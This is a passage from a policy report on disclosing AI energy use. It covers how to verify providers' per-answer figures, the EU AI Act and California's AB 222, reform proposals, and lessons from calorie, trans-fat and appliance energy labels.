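A provider that charges by the token gains from overstating tokens, but one that wants to look green gains from understating energy. If a rule required providers to calculate the energy figure from the billed token count, overstating tokens would also raise the reported energy. The two incentives would partly offset each other, although a provider could still understate the energy per token. On a flat monthly subscription, overstating tokens brings in no extra money, so only the incentive to understate energy remains. A company that bills by energy,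 as Neuralwatt can, has a reason to overstate it.

A verified token count would still leave the batch size, the hardware and the building overhead unchecked, so checking the energy figure requires other methods.

### Benchmarks and meters

The simplest check is to run the same test on every provider's models, using the same hardware. This is difficult with closed models because the companies don't release the weights. AI Energy Score's *Submission Portal* lets companies run the benchmark in their own environment and upload the logs, provided they agree that the logs are accurate and unaltered. Buyers can then compare closed models with open ones. But the test can't show whether a company submitted the version it sells, or how efficiently it runs that version for customers.

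An auditor with access to the meters could check the real service by picking hours at random, so that the provider couldn't prepare, and comparing the electricity used in those hours with the sum of the figures attached to the answers. The auditor could also recalculate the figures for a sample of answers from the server's records, which would reveal whether the provider was attributing one model's or customer's energy use to another. The measuring tools need checking too. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (2025) compares estimates from CodeCarbon, a popular software tool, with external measurements. An audit with access to the meters gives the strongest evidence, but it is expensive and exposes details that companies treat as trade secrets.

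### Reconciling the answers with the electricity bill

A simpler check is to add up the figures disclosed for each answer over a year and compare the total with the provider's electricity bill. Suppose the provider's data centres use 100 GWh that year, including 25 GWh for training and research and 5 GWh for other services. The remaining 70 GWh is used to produce 200 billion answers, so the true mean is 0.35 Wh per answer.

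The table shows what an outsider would find in six cases. The last column is the 100 GWh of electricity on the bill minus everything the provider has declared.

| What the provider does | Answers × reported mean | Declared training and other work | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports everything correctly | 70 GWh | 30 GWh | 0 |
| Leaves out idle machines and reports 0.30 Wh | 60 GWh | 30 GWh | 10 GWh |
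| Reports a median of 0.10 Wh as the mean | 20 GWh | 30 GWh | 50 GWh |
| Reports 0.30 Wh and moves 10 GWh to "research" | 60 GWh | 40 GWh | 0 |
| Reports 0.30 Wh and counts 233 billion answers | 70 GWh | 30 GWh | 0 |
| Understates one model and overstates another | 70 GWh | 30 GWh | 0 |

The check catches the second and third cases, in which the provider has left equipment out or used the wrong statistic. Such gaps can arise without dishonesty. For example, Carl Boettiger's public dashboard assigns the measured power of a few servers to the models running on them. It counts only the GPUs and excludes time when a server isn't running a model, so the sum of its totals would fall short of the electricity bill.

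In the next two cases, the provider hides the same 10 GWh by relabelling it or by counting some automatic calls as answers. An auditor would need separate meters for training to catch the first and a fixed definition of an answer to catch the second.

The last case is the most serious for anyone choosing a model. Suppose half the answers come from a small model that uses 0.20 Wh per answer and half from a large one that uses 0.50 Wh. If the provider reports 0.30 Wh and 0.40 Wh, the total is still 70 GWh, but the large model appears to use a third more energy per answer than the small one when it uses two and a half times as much. Reconciliation also can't test the carbon figure, because an electricity total doesn't show whether the power came from coal or wind.

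To estimate the electricity used per answer, outsiders need a company's total electricity use and its number of answers, and they rarely have either. Companies seldom publish the number of answers, although some legal proposals would require it. Electricity data may improve in the United States, where the Energy Information Administration proposed in November 2026 an annual survey of data centres of 1 megawatt or more. *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (Voltgrid News, 2026) puts the number of filers at 1,400. But an AI company may share a rented building with others or run its models on another company's servers, so each site's figure would have to be divided among the companies that use it before it could be compared with any one company's number of answers.

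### Penalties for false figures

Penalties can make up for infrequent checks. If an auditor would catch a false figure one time in ten, a fine of more than ten times what the provider gained from it would make lying unprofitable on average. The attestation that AI Energy Score asks for would be more credible if a false one led to a fine like this.

A penalty works only if the statement is precise enough for someone to prove it false. A regulator would struggle to show that Sam Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh was wrong, because he didn't define it. An auditor with access to Google's records could test the company's figure of 0.24 Wh against the method it published.

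## Who must publish what: current law and proposals

No law requires an AI company to show users how much energy an answer used. Ebert and colleagues compared environmental rules in eleven jurisdictions in early 2026 and found none that makes companies publish any inference figure, whether per answer, per model or per year. The EU measures that followed in 2026 did not add such a requirement. Most existing rules apply to data centres, and only the EU has binding energy rules for AI models themselves.

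| Rule | What companies report | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Computing and energy for each general-purpose model, chiefly for training | Regulators, in confidence |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The same, plus the computing used for inference | Regulators, in confidence |
| EU data-centre database | Energy, water and other indicators for sites of 500 kW or more | Regulators; the public sees only totals |
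| EU data-centre rating, from summer 2027 | A grade from A to G for each site | The public |
| California's AB 222 (a bill) | Energy to develop each large model, and to run it each year | The public |

### What the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 53 and Annex XI of the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, must keep technical documentation. It must include the computing used in training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The duty took effect in August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

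A provider without meter readings can estimate the energy figure from the computing resources used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. For example, if training took 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and each chip managed 400 trillion a second, the run needed 25 billion chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours. At 900 watts per chip, including its share of the server, and a PUE of 1.1, the total is about 6.9 GWh. This estimate could be off by a factor of two if the assumed speed is wrong.

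The provider gives these figures only to authorities, which the Act binds to confidentiality, so the public never sees them. Ebert and colleagues conclude that researchers and campaigners therefore learn nothing from them. A user choosing between two chatbots learns nothing from them either. The closest the Act comes to a per-answer disclosure is its duty to mark AI-generated content, which concerns where the content came from, not the resources used to produce it.

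Some of this caution dates from the negotiations. Euronews (2024) quotes Irina Orssich, the Commission's head of AI sector policy, as saying that AI's effect on energy use came up in the talks but "it was hardly possible to measure it." That objection was fair at the time, but it is weaker now that Google has metered a very widely used service and published its method.

### Whether the duty covers inference

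Annex XI refers to a model's energy consumption in a part about developing the model, and doesn't mention inference. Ebert and colleagues therefore read the requirement as applying to training. The drafting history supports their reading. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The EU AI Act and environmental protection*, the European Parliament's draft left room to count environmental impacts during deployment, but the final negotiations removed most of the environmental provisions.

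MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) describes the law more broadly, as covering both training and operations. The ordinary meaning of a model's "energy consumption" arguably includes the energy it consumes while people use it. But a provider that documented only training would probably have a good defence, given the heading under which the duty appears.

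The narrow reading leaves out a lot of energy. Enlit, an energy-industry publisher, reports that the European Environment Agency, citing MIT research, puts inference at 80% to 90% of AI computing. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate that inference accounted for only 29% of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024. But even 29% is several times the share that the same estimate gives for OpenAI's final training runs.

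The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of guidelines from 2025 that most major AI companies signed, partly fills the gap. Providers that follow it should document how much computing they use for inference. Following the Code is one way to show compliance with the Act, but a provider can leave at any time and prove compliance in another way. Ebert and colleagues expect companies to do so if they think a requirement goes beyond the law. The inference requirement is an obvious candidate for that objection.

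The number of operations is also a poor proxy for energy use, because larger batches sharply reduce the energy per token while the operations per token stay essentially the same. A regulator who knew only the number of operations could not tell how efficiently a service uses energy.

### The missing-data exemption

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who followed the Act through the legislative process, says the Code also weakens the duty on training by excusing providers in some cases where they lack energy data. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application* that Lagodinsky argued this breaks the law's binding text and makes the duty unenforceable. He complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

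The Commission held that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend parts of it. Lagodinsky also wanted the Commission to approve the Code through an implementing act, which would give it general validity across the EU. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked the Commission to explain its position on both points, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

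Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announces the outcome, which only encourages the Commission to meet those objectives. An Ombudsman can't overrule the Commission, so the decision did not itself change the Code.

Lagodinsky seems to have the stronger argument. The Act already allows an estimate when energy data is missing, and it separately requires the provider to document the computing used in training. That documentation gives the provider most of what it needs for the estimate. A developer that rents its chips may not know the building's energy overhead or the power each server draws, but it can use typical values and disclose that it did.

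### A possible label for models

In April 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on how to measure the energy use and emissions of AI models and systems. It ran until 15 May and fed into a study also meant to help design a possible energy and emissions label. According to Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU*, the Commission sought responses from companies of all sizes that develop or deploy AI, and from their suppliers. It asked whether they could get the data needed to assess training and inference, and which performance indicators would be suitable. (Energy per token, for instance, would make agents look more efficient than they are.) Respondents filled in an anonymous questionnaire, and the Commission promised to publish only an aggregated summary.

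MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the Commission lacks a legal basis under the AI Act to impose a label. If so, the EU would need to amend the Act or use another law to make one compulsory. Article 53 does let the Commission set methods for measuring and calculating what providers document, so a common method could arrive well before a public label. It would be useful even if only regulators read the results, because two providers can currently document the same model's energy use in incompatible ways.

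### Grades for data centres, secrecy for single sites

The EU has moved faster on data centres, and operators of those of 500 kW or more already report to a European database. Under a draft regulation of March 2026, the database would automatically issue electronic labels based on those reports. The aims, according to the European Commission's *Rating scheme for data centres in the EU* (2026), are to make data centres in a region easier to compare and to help buyers make better-informed purchases.

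Stan (2026) reported in *EU tells Big Tech* that the Commission had planned to adopt the scheme by the end of June, but a dispute over nuclear power delayed it. The Commission unveiled the rules on 21 September. They take effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the member states object during a scrutiny period. Minimum performance rules will not come until 2027, according to Euronews' *EU moves to curb energy and water for data centres* (2026).

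From summer 2027, the label will grade data centres from A to G, like the EU's labels for appliances, on energy efficiency, water use and clean power. An efficiency grade doesn't show how much electricity a site uses, so a huge data centre could earn an A and still strain the local grid. The grade also doesn't cover the models running inside, so a wasteful model would benefit from the grade of an efficient building.

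A 2024 EU law prohibits the Commission and national governments from sharing data on individual data centres, after technology companies campaigned for confidentiality on commercial grounds. In September 2026 Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch non-profit newsroom, challenged this secrecy in a complaint under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives people a right to environmental information. Stanciuc (2026), in *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*, quotes the newsroom's argument that using ratios instead of consumption figures "has no basis in technical constraints". The treaty's compliance committee was due to rule in November on whether the complaint was admissible.

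The totals the Commission publishes are hard to interpret without figures for each site. They show 20.7 TWh of electricity and more than 8 million cubic metres of water used in 2025, but Revolve's *Energy Costs Remain Out of Sight in the AI Act* (2025) puts data centres at about 3% of EU electricity demand, which would be roughly 70 to 80 TWh. Smaller sites fall below the reporting threshold, and the Commission's data are incomplete, so much of the difference may be missing reports. Site-level figures would let outsiders see who had failed to report.

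Rules for data centres also apply only within the jurisdiction that sets them. A question typed in Lisbon may go to a server in Virginia, which the EU's rating doesn't cover. Ebert and colleagues warn that providers can put their computing where disclosure rules are weak and still serve users everywhere. Rules that apply to the model are harder to avoid this way, because the AI Act covers any general-purpose model that a company places on the EU market, wherever the servers are.

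Other countries also mostly regulate buildings. Japan requires large energy users, including data centres, to report their consumption and their plans for improvement. It wants data centres to reach a PUE of 1.4 by 2030, a modest goal given that Google's average is already about 1.09. China sets efficiency standards for data centres but has no specific disclosure rules for them or for AI. Britain and Canada impose few rules.

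### AB 222 and other American bills

The American bill closest to a model-level disclosure was California's AB 222, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 222* (2025), the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Before releasing such a model, its developer would have been required to publish the total energy used to develop it and the share of that energy generated in California. The figures had to be free to read and understandable to an ordinary person.

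An amendment added a requirement for a yearly figure, starting in January 2027, for the energy the developer used to run the model. The figure did not cover energy used by other companies that run an open model. The amendment also changed "calculate" to "estimate", which made the duty easier to meet but gave companies more freedom in choosing a method.

AB 222 would have made public much of what the AI Act keeps confidential, but it would not have produced a figure per answer. The provider in the earlier example used 70 GWh to give 200 billion answers. Under the bill, it would have published the 70 GWh but could have kept the number of answers secret, so outsiders could not have calculated the mean of 0.35 Wh per answer. The bill's term "develop" is also ambiguous. If it includes experiments and failed runs, the figure could be many times higher than for the final run alone.

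When companies publish little, legislators have to rely on sources such as press estimates. The analysis also cites one that a 100-word AI-written email takes 0.14 kWh, about 400 times Sam Altman's figure for an average ChatGPT query.

California's AB 222 cleared its first committee by 13 votes to 5, but it had not become law by early 2026. At that point, Ebert and colleagues found that American states were regulating the energy use of data centres and the transparency of AI, but not the energy use of individual models. AB 2013, which is law in California, requires developers to post summaries of their training data, but not of their energy or computing use. In Virginia, the sponsor of HB 2035, a 2025 bill on data-centre reporting, withdrew it at a subcommittee hearing.

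There is even less at the federal level. Ebert and colleagues describe recent environmental bills in Congress as largely symbolic. The Securities and Exchange Commission has stopped enforcing its climate disclosure rules, and an executive order is intended to override state laws on AI. The survey that the Energy Information Administration proposed in November 2026 would cover data centres, not models.

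### Trade secrets and security

Business groups opposed AB 222 mainly by arguing that energy figures would reveal trade secrets. Under California law, information is a trade secret only if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A company can easily meet the second requirement by not disclosing its figures, so the dispute is over whether keeping them secret gives them economic value.

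The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found little support for the claim that disclosing energy use would harm AI developers. Google had disclosed the energy used to train its language models in 2022 and 2023 without any apparent harm, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had gained from showing that its model needed less. These examples suggest that companies can disclose energy use without serious harm, although they tend to volunteer figures that make them look good. The committee also argued that competitors could probably estimate AI energy use from company-wide totals, but this seems wrong because those totals include everything else a company runs.

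Ebert and colleagues argue that a rival could not work out a model's design from its total energy use, because many combinations of architecture, numerical precision, batch size, scheduling, caching, cooling and other factors could produce the same total. This argument is persuasive for an average but less so for a figure on every answer, because a rival could send thousands of carefully chosen prompts and see how the energy changed with length, time of day and type of question. A provider could reduce this risk by rounding the figures.

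The technical reply doesn't apply to query numbers, which Ebert and colleagues also want companies to publish. Competitors could learn little about a company's hardware from these numbers, but a good deal about its market share and growth. Ebert and colleagues acknowledge that providers may consider the numbers commercially sensitive, but conclude that trade-secret protection does not apply to any of their proposed disclosures. A regulator could compromise by publishing the numbers after a delay or in broad bands, although bands would make it harder to check the energy figures against the total.

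Opponents of AB 222 also warned of cyberattacks and espionage. They said Virginia's HB 2035 had failed over national security, but the committee's analysts found no evidence of this in the legislature's archives. Owners of large buildings in California already report their energy use to a state agency, which shows it on an interactive map, and the analysts knew of no serious security problem this had caused. It is hard to see how an attacker would use a figure for the average energy of a chatbot answer.

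A more practical objection was that data centres do many jobs at once, so it is difficult to isolate the energy used for AI. This is a much bigger problem for a data centre owner that houses other companies' servers than for an AI developer, which knows which machines its models run on. Google solved it by matching models to machines.

### What Ebert and colleagues propose

Ebert and colleagues want the EU to amend Article 53 so that providers publish the energy and water their models use for inference. Each provider would give a yearly total for each AI system, including its carbon emissions, together with data that outsiders could use to test the total:

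- the number of queries
- the median, mode and standard deviation of the energy per prompt, as well as the mean
- the share of answers that came from a cache, meaning stored answers that needed no new computation
- the region that handles queries from each country or state, and whether the site draws on the local grid or its own power source.

The number of queries and the mean would let outsiders check the yearly total. The cache share would keep readers from mistaking more caching for a more efficient model. If new answers use 0.40 Wh each, and a fifth of all answers come from a cache and use almost none, the mean is 0.32 Wh. More caching would lower it further.

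The choice of statistics could be better. In the earlier example of ten queries, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 Wh each occur twice, so there is no single mode, and with precise measurements hardly any value would repeat. The standard deviation is 1.7 Wh, which few readers could use. The share of energy used by the most energy-intensive tenth of queries would show the spread more directly.

People may also want locations disclosed so they know where a company processes their personal data. EU privacy law requires companies to disclose transfers outside the EU. But when a user's device sends data directly to a company's server in the United States, the law doesn't count this as a transfer.

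For ordinary users, the main proposal is a rating of one to five stars, based on AI Energy Score. Providers would show it on their home page and when a user signs up or picks a model. Cloud services and sites that host open models would also have to show it. Ebert and colleagues suggest introducing the rating through the Consumer Rights Directive, which already provides for a reparability score on some products. Adding an energy score to the directive would avoid the gap in the AI Act that hinders the Commission's label.

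Star ratings would depend heavily on the test used, because AI Energy Score ranks models by running single queries, and those rankings may not hold on a busy server. Providers of closed models would also have to submit them for independent testing, which none is currently required to do.

Ebert and colleagues would also require platforms to switch reasoning off by default and show how much more energy it uses beside the button that turns it on. This may be the most useful disclosure they propose, because users would see it just before making a choice that can increase energy use many times over. However, people who never change the setting would get worse answers to hard questions.

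Their right to a "green model" has a similar weakness. They define a green model as the one in a provider's range with the best energy score that can produce the required kind of output, such as text or video. The definition doesn't require the model to be good at the task, so repeated attempts could cancel the energy saving.

To enforce the rules, the Commission's AI Office would conduct audits, approved researchers would gain a right to access data, and consumer groups could demand information and take providers to court. Ebert and colleagues accept that providers may find it burdensome to supply the detailed figures, and they leave out a full life-cycle assessment to keep the requirements realistic. A company that already meters its machines, as Google does, would have little new to measure, and most of the extra cost would come from audits and legal review.

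Small providers would find disclosure harder, especially if they rent their chips. A threshold could exempt them, but AB 222's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations would suit inference poorly. A model that took a lot of compute to train may have few users, and a small reasoning model can use more energy per prompt than a much larger one. A threshold based on the energy used for inference would be better. A service that gives a million answers a day at 0.3 Wh each uses about 110 MWh a year, as much as ten American homes, and regulators could reasonably exempt it.

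Different national rules would add to the cost, particularly if each country chose its own system boundary. Ebert and colleagues would like a global agreement under the United Nations but doubt one is possible in the current political climate. Failing that, they want researchers and industry to develop a common measurement method, which governments could adopt later. That seems more realistic, and it would spare companies from calculating the same model's energy use in several ways.

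### A figure with every answer

The most concrete proposal for a per-answer figure comes from ITK Dev, a software team at the Danish city of Aarhus. In *CO2 and Energy Estimates for LLM Inference*, the team asks companies that host models to add three lines to the response header, the block of data a server sends ahead of each reply. These lines would give the estimated energy in watt-hours, the type of chip and the region of the data centre. Users would see them only if an app displayed them.

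The energy figure is more useful with the region, because emissions depend on the grid. If the header gives 0.3 Wh, the carbon dioxide emitted is 0.006 grams on a Nordic grid with plenty of hydropower (about 20 grams per kilowatt-hour) and 0.24 grams on a grid dominated by coal (800 grams per kilowatt-hour). An app could look up the grid's current emissions per kilowatt-hour and do this calculation itself, so the host would not have to choose between market-based and location-based accounting.

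ITK Dev wants the header because it says published estimates differ by up to 200 times, although the carbon estimates it cites, from 0.03 to about 68 grams per query, differ by more than 2,000 times. It also asks hosts for background data, including how busy the chips are, the power usage effectiveness (PUE) and the source of the electricity. Companies could supply most of this background data once a year.

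The three lines would not be enough for a legal duty, because a host could comply by sending "0.3" with every reply, long or short. The header would also need to show whether the figure is measured or estimated, which method and system boundary it uses, and whether it covers one model call or the whole instruction. For an agent, the software would have to add up the figures from every call, which is easy if they all use the same boundary.

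A business could learn much more about its own use from a header than from the plan by Ebert and colleagues. For example, it could find out which of its programs uses the most energy, which it could not learn from a yearly average for everyone's queries. But headers give the public nothing to compare before choosing a model, and outsiders would find them hard to check without the yearly totals and query numbers.

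Some services already show such figures voluntarily. Hugging Face's Chat UI Energy, an open-source chat interface, displays an energy estimate with each reply. ChatNetZero, a chatbot about climate pledges, also displays its energy use. The French government's compar:IA shows answers from two unnamed models side by side and reveals the models' names and estimated energy use after the user picks a favourite. Users can therefore compare two models on their own question, which a single number would not let them do.

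These services can show good figures only for models whose hardware they or their hosts can measure. For closed models, they must rely on outside estimates. Annex XII of the AI Act lists the information that model providers must give to businesses that build products on their models, and Ebert and colleagues want to add inference energy and computing locations to that list. An independent app could then show its users a figure based on the provider's own data, even if the provider's chatbot never displayed one.

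## What labels on food, appliances and apps have changed

Labels on food, appliances and apps have had very uneven results. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil offered an influential explanation in *Full Disclosure* (2007), which compares disclosure rules in the United States and elsewhere. They argue that a successful label starts a cycle in which buyers use the information in a decision they already make, enough of them choose differently for companies to notice, and the companies improve their products in response. The cycle can break at any step, for instance if buyers get the information after they have decided.

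Restaurant hygiene grades fit this account well. Los Angeles introduced letter grades for restaurant windows in 1998, so diners see the grade at the door and can choose another restaurant. An early study credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. In 2019, however, Daniel Ho and colleagues found the same fall in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading, because a large salmonella outbreak had raised the earlier numbers across Southern California. A label can meet all of the theory's conditions without clear evidence that it improved anyone's health.

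### Calories on packets and menus

Packaged food carries a calorie count in its nutrition panel, and several countries require large restaurant chains to show one on menus. The companies that sell the food supply these figures, and public authorities check some of them. The figures can be quite inaccurate. *Accuracy of menu calorie labelling in the England out-of-home food sector* cites American tests in which 96% of popular snacks were within 20% of the calories on the label, but low-calorie restaurant meals contained an average of 18% more calories than stated.

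Three reviews have pooled the research on how people and companies respond to food labels. Cochrane's *Can calorie (energy) labelling change people's selection and consumption of food* (2025) covers 25 studies of calorie labels. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) combined 60 studies of many kinds of food labels. *Mandatory Calorie Disclosure* (2018) combined 186 studies of what people choose and 41 of what retailers offer.

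| Review | Buyers | Makers |
|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | Chose 11 fewer kcal in a 600-kcal meal (1.8%); may have eaten 35 fewer (5.9%) | Not covered |
| Shangguan and colleagues | Took in 6.6% fewer calories and 10.6% less fat; ate 13.5% more vegetables | Cut trans fat by 64.3% and sodium by 8.9%; no significant change in calories, sugar or saturated fat |
| *Mandatory Calorie Disclosure* | Chose 27 fewer kcal | Offered 15 fewer kcal |

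Cochrane's figure of 11 kcal is the most reliable of these. It comes from 16 randomised studies with 9,850 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5 to 15 kcal. The figure for calories eaten is much less certain, because most of the studies behind it were short and took place in laboratories. Shangguan and colleagues found larger effects, but many of the studies they included were not randomised.

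Since April 2022, England has required restaurants, cafés and pubs to show calories if they belong to a business with at least 250 employees. Polden, Jones and colleagues (2024, *Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling*) surveyed 6,578 customers as they left these places, some before the law and some after. The share who noticed calorie information rose from 16.5% to 31.8%, and the share who used it to choose rose from about 2% to 6%. Customers did not clearly buy fewer calories. The best estimate was a rise of 11 kcal per customer, with an uncertainty interval from a fall of 27 to a rise of 50.

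Kalbus, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England’s calorie labelling*, used purchase records from a panel of about 7,500 people. They estimated an immediate fall of 96 kcal from a weekly average of 2,349, but the interval around that estimate ran from a fall of 471 to a rise of 280. They found no evidence of a change.

Neither English study is precise enough to rule out Cochrane's 1.8% reduction. That would be about 18 kcal per customer in the survey and 42 kcal a week in the panel, both well inside the intervals. But so few people used the labels that each would have had to cut many calories to produce even a small average reduction. If the law led an extra 4% of customers to use them, each of those customers would have to cut about 270 kcal to lower the average by 11 kcal.

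Restaurants changed their menus slightly. *Changes in energy content of menu items at out-of-home food outlets* (Essman, Burgoine and colleagues, 2025) compared the online menus of 78 chains in September 2021 and September 2022. The average item had 9 kcal (2%) less in the second year. The chains had dropped items averaging 458 kcal and added ones averaging 434, but hardly changed the dishes they kept. The study counted every item equally, however well it sold, so it can't show how much less people ate. In the United States, new dishes at large chains had 25% fewer calories than older ones after national labelling began in 2018, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Calorie labeling may be prompting healthier restaurant meals*.

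Companies are much more likely to show the figures when the law requires it. Sommer, McCormick and colleagues (2026) report in *Rapid Evidence Review* that only 17% of 104 large chains in the UK showed calories at the point of choice while the scheme was voluntary. In the United States, 94% of the largest chains complied within seven months of the national rule. A rule can also have effects outside the place that adopts it. In Australia, large chains showed energy figures about as often in states without a legal duty as in states with one, probably because they used the same menus everywhere. Compliance was weaker on websites and delivery apps, even where the law covered them.

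### Trans fat

Manufacturers responded much more strongly to labels for trans fat. Trans fat raises "bad" cholesterol, and most of it came from partially hydrogenated oils, which are vegetable oils made semi-solid for baking and frying. Since 2006, American manufacturers have had to declare how many grams of trans fat each serving contains.

Otite, Jacobson and colleagues (2013), in *Trends in Trans Fatty Acids Reformulations of US Supermarket and Brand-Name Foods*, followed 270 products that still contained at least half a gram of trans fat per serving in 2007. By 2011, makers had reduced the trans fat in two thirds of them, and the average had fallen by 49%, from 1.9 to 0.9 grams per serving. The decline slowed over time, from 30% in the first year to 12% over the next two and 3% in the last. The sample excludes products whose makers had removed the trans fat before 2007, so the full response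 was larger.

The trans fat label also had a loophole. American rules let a maker print "0 g" if a serving contains less than half a gram, so someone who eats four servings with 0.4 grams each takes in 1.6 grams from food labelled as having none. Half of the 146 products that makers had brought below this threshold still contained partially hydrogenated oils. *Prevalence of Partially Hydrogenated Oils in US Packaged Foods, 2012* (Clapp, Curtis and colleagues, 2014) found the oils in 9% of 4,340 top-selling products, and 84% of the products containing them listed zero trans fat. An AI provider that rounded "less than 0.5 Wh" down to zero could likewise hide the energy use of most ordinary chatbot answers.

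*Blood Levels of Trans Fats Among American Adults Fell* (Restrepo, 2017) reports that these levels dropped by 52.5% between 1999–2000 and 2009–2010. Trans fat labels can't account for all of the drop, because national dietary advice also changed in 2005 and some cities restricted partially hydrogenated oils. The type of trans fat common in dairy products also fell by 51.3%, almost as much as a type common in those oils. Either the two types aren't reliable markers of where the fat came from, or people had changed their diets in other ways.

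Disclosure did not remove all partially hydrogenated oils from food. The American food regulator, the FDA (2015), withdrew the oils' status as generally recognised as safe and gave companies until June 2018 to comply.

Dariush Mozaffarian, senior author on the 2019 meta-analysis, suggests in Tufts University's *Front and center* (2018) that companies can change additives more easily than natural ingredients. That would explain why trans fat and sodium fell while calories did not. A biscuit maker can switch oils without most customers noticing, but a restaurant that cuts calories may have to serve less food. The MRC Epidemiology Unit at Cambridge similarly reports that chains in England may fear customers' reactions to smaller portions. Sugar in British soft drinks, which is easier to replace, fell after a levy in 2018.

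By this reasoning, AI companies would respond to an energy figure mainly by improving their chips, batching and cooling, because users can't see those changes. They already have a reason to make these improvements, since they pay for the electricity. They would be less likely to shorten answers or use smaller models, because users would notice those changes as they notice smaller portions of food.

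### Warnings and thresholds in Chile

Since 2016, Chile has required black warning signs on packaged food that is high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories. Manufacturers declare the contents, and the law sets the limits, which tightened in three phases. The sugar limit for solid food fell from 22.5 to 10 grams per 100 grams.

*Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages* (Rebolledo, Ferrer-Rosende et al., 2025) applied the law's final nutrient limits to best-selling products from each period. The share that exceeded at least one limit fell from 70.8% before the law to 52.5% in 2020. Among liquids, it fell from 51.9% to 26.1%. The law also restricted advertising to children and sales in schools, so the warning signs account for only part of the change.

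Barahona, Otero and Otero Ruiz-Tagle, in *Food Labeling Policies*, estimate that Chileans' sugar intake fell by 9% and their calorie intake by 6%. Shoppers mostly switched between similar products, such as two breakfast cereals, and responded more when the label told them something new. Many food makers adjusted their recipes to get just below a limit. Companies would probably respond to a star rating for AI models in the same way, by tuning models to reach the next star on the test.

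A warning or a grade may put more pressure on makers than a number does. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* found that nearly all studies of labels that interpret the number showed some effect on recipes, but neither of the two studies of plain-number labels did. Two studies are only limited evidence, and Shangguan and colleagues found no consistent difference between types of label. Still, a bare figure under an AI answer has the same weakness as a plain-number label, because few people know whether 0.3 Wh is high or low.

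### The European energy label

The EU's energy label for household appliances is probably the strongest precedent for an AI energy rating. The manufacturer tests each model by an official method, declares the result and enters the model in a public database. National authorities check a sample.

The method makes machines of different sizes comparable. For a washing machine, it measures the electricity used on a standard programme with full, half and quarter loads. It then compares the weighted average with a reference value for the machine's capacity in kilograms:

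Reference energy per cycle (kWh) = 0.392 + 0.0846 × capacity − 0.0025 × capacity²

Index = 100 × measured energy per cycle ÷ reference energy per cycle

For a machine that holds 8 kilograms, the reference is 0.909 kWh. A model that uses 0.47 kWh has an index just under 52, the limit for an A. One that uses 0.60 kWh has an index of 66, which is a C. Separate EU rules set minimum standards for washing and rinsing, so a manufacturer can't get an A for a machine that washes or rinses poorly.

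Buyers can trust the energy comparison on appliance labels because the machines do the same job to an acceptable standard. AI models have no equivalent standard, so a fair rating would need to set a minimum score on each task or report energy per finished task.

The test must also resemble ordinary use. In 2018 an EU court annulled the label for vacuum cleaners after the manufacturer Dyson challenged it, because the official test used machines with empty dust containers. A provider could raise the same objection to an AI rating based on single queries.

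Like the EU's planned grades for data centres, the appliance grade measures efficiency rather than total use. A washing machine that holds 10 kilograms of laundry can earn an A even though it uses more electricity per cycle (0.51 kWh) than a B-rated machine that holds 8 kilograms (0.48 kWh).

### Rescaling the grades

As appliances improved, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ to the top of its energy label scale. In March 2021 it returned to a plain A to G scale for the first groups of products, and some models fell from A+++ to B or C. The European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) cites research by Corinne Faure and colleagues in which people were willing to pay more for top-rated refrigerators under the new scale than under the old one. The effect disappeared when people saw both labels, as they did during the changeover. The research was a choice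 experiment with German households, although the Commission describes it as based on market data.

When the EU rescales a label, it aims to leave class A empty at first and to keep most models out of it for at least ten years. That has largely worked for refrigerators and dishwashers, but 90% of registered washing machine models reached class A within six years, so the label now hardly distinguishes between them. Televisions and monitors have improved more slowly than expected, and 25% of models are in class G. Each revision that led to the 2021 labels took four to five years. At that pace, an AI rating would be out of date before it reached users, because companies often replace an AI model within two years.

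### What the energy label changed

In the Commission's survey of 20,073 recent buyers, 62% said they used the main energy information. Among buyers of large kitchen and laundry appliances who saw the label, about 90% said they used it in their decision. People may overstate how much a label influenced them, so sales are better evidence. In a Norwegian field experiment published by Steffen Kallbekken and colleagues in 2013, shops displayed lifetime electricity costs and trained their staff to explain them. The tumble dryers they sold used 4.9% less energy on average, but there was no effect on fridge-freezers.

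The Commission cites research by Anne Kesselring, which found that the label changed consumers' choices and that competition between producers was a key part of the market's response. More producers entered the higher classes, and prices there fell. Fung, Graham and Weil describe this cycle, in which consumers respond to disclosure and producers respond to consumers.

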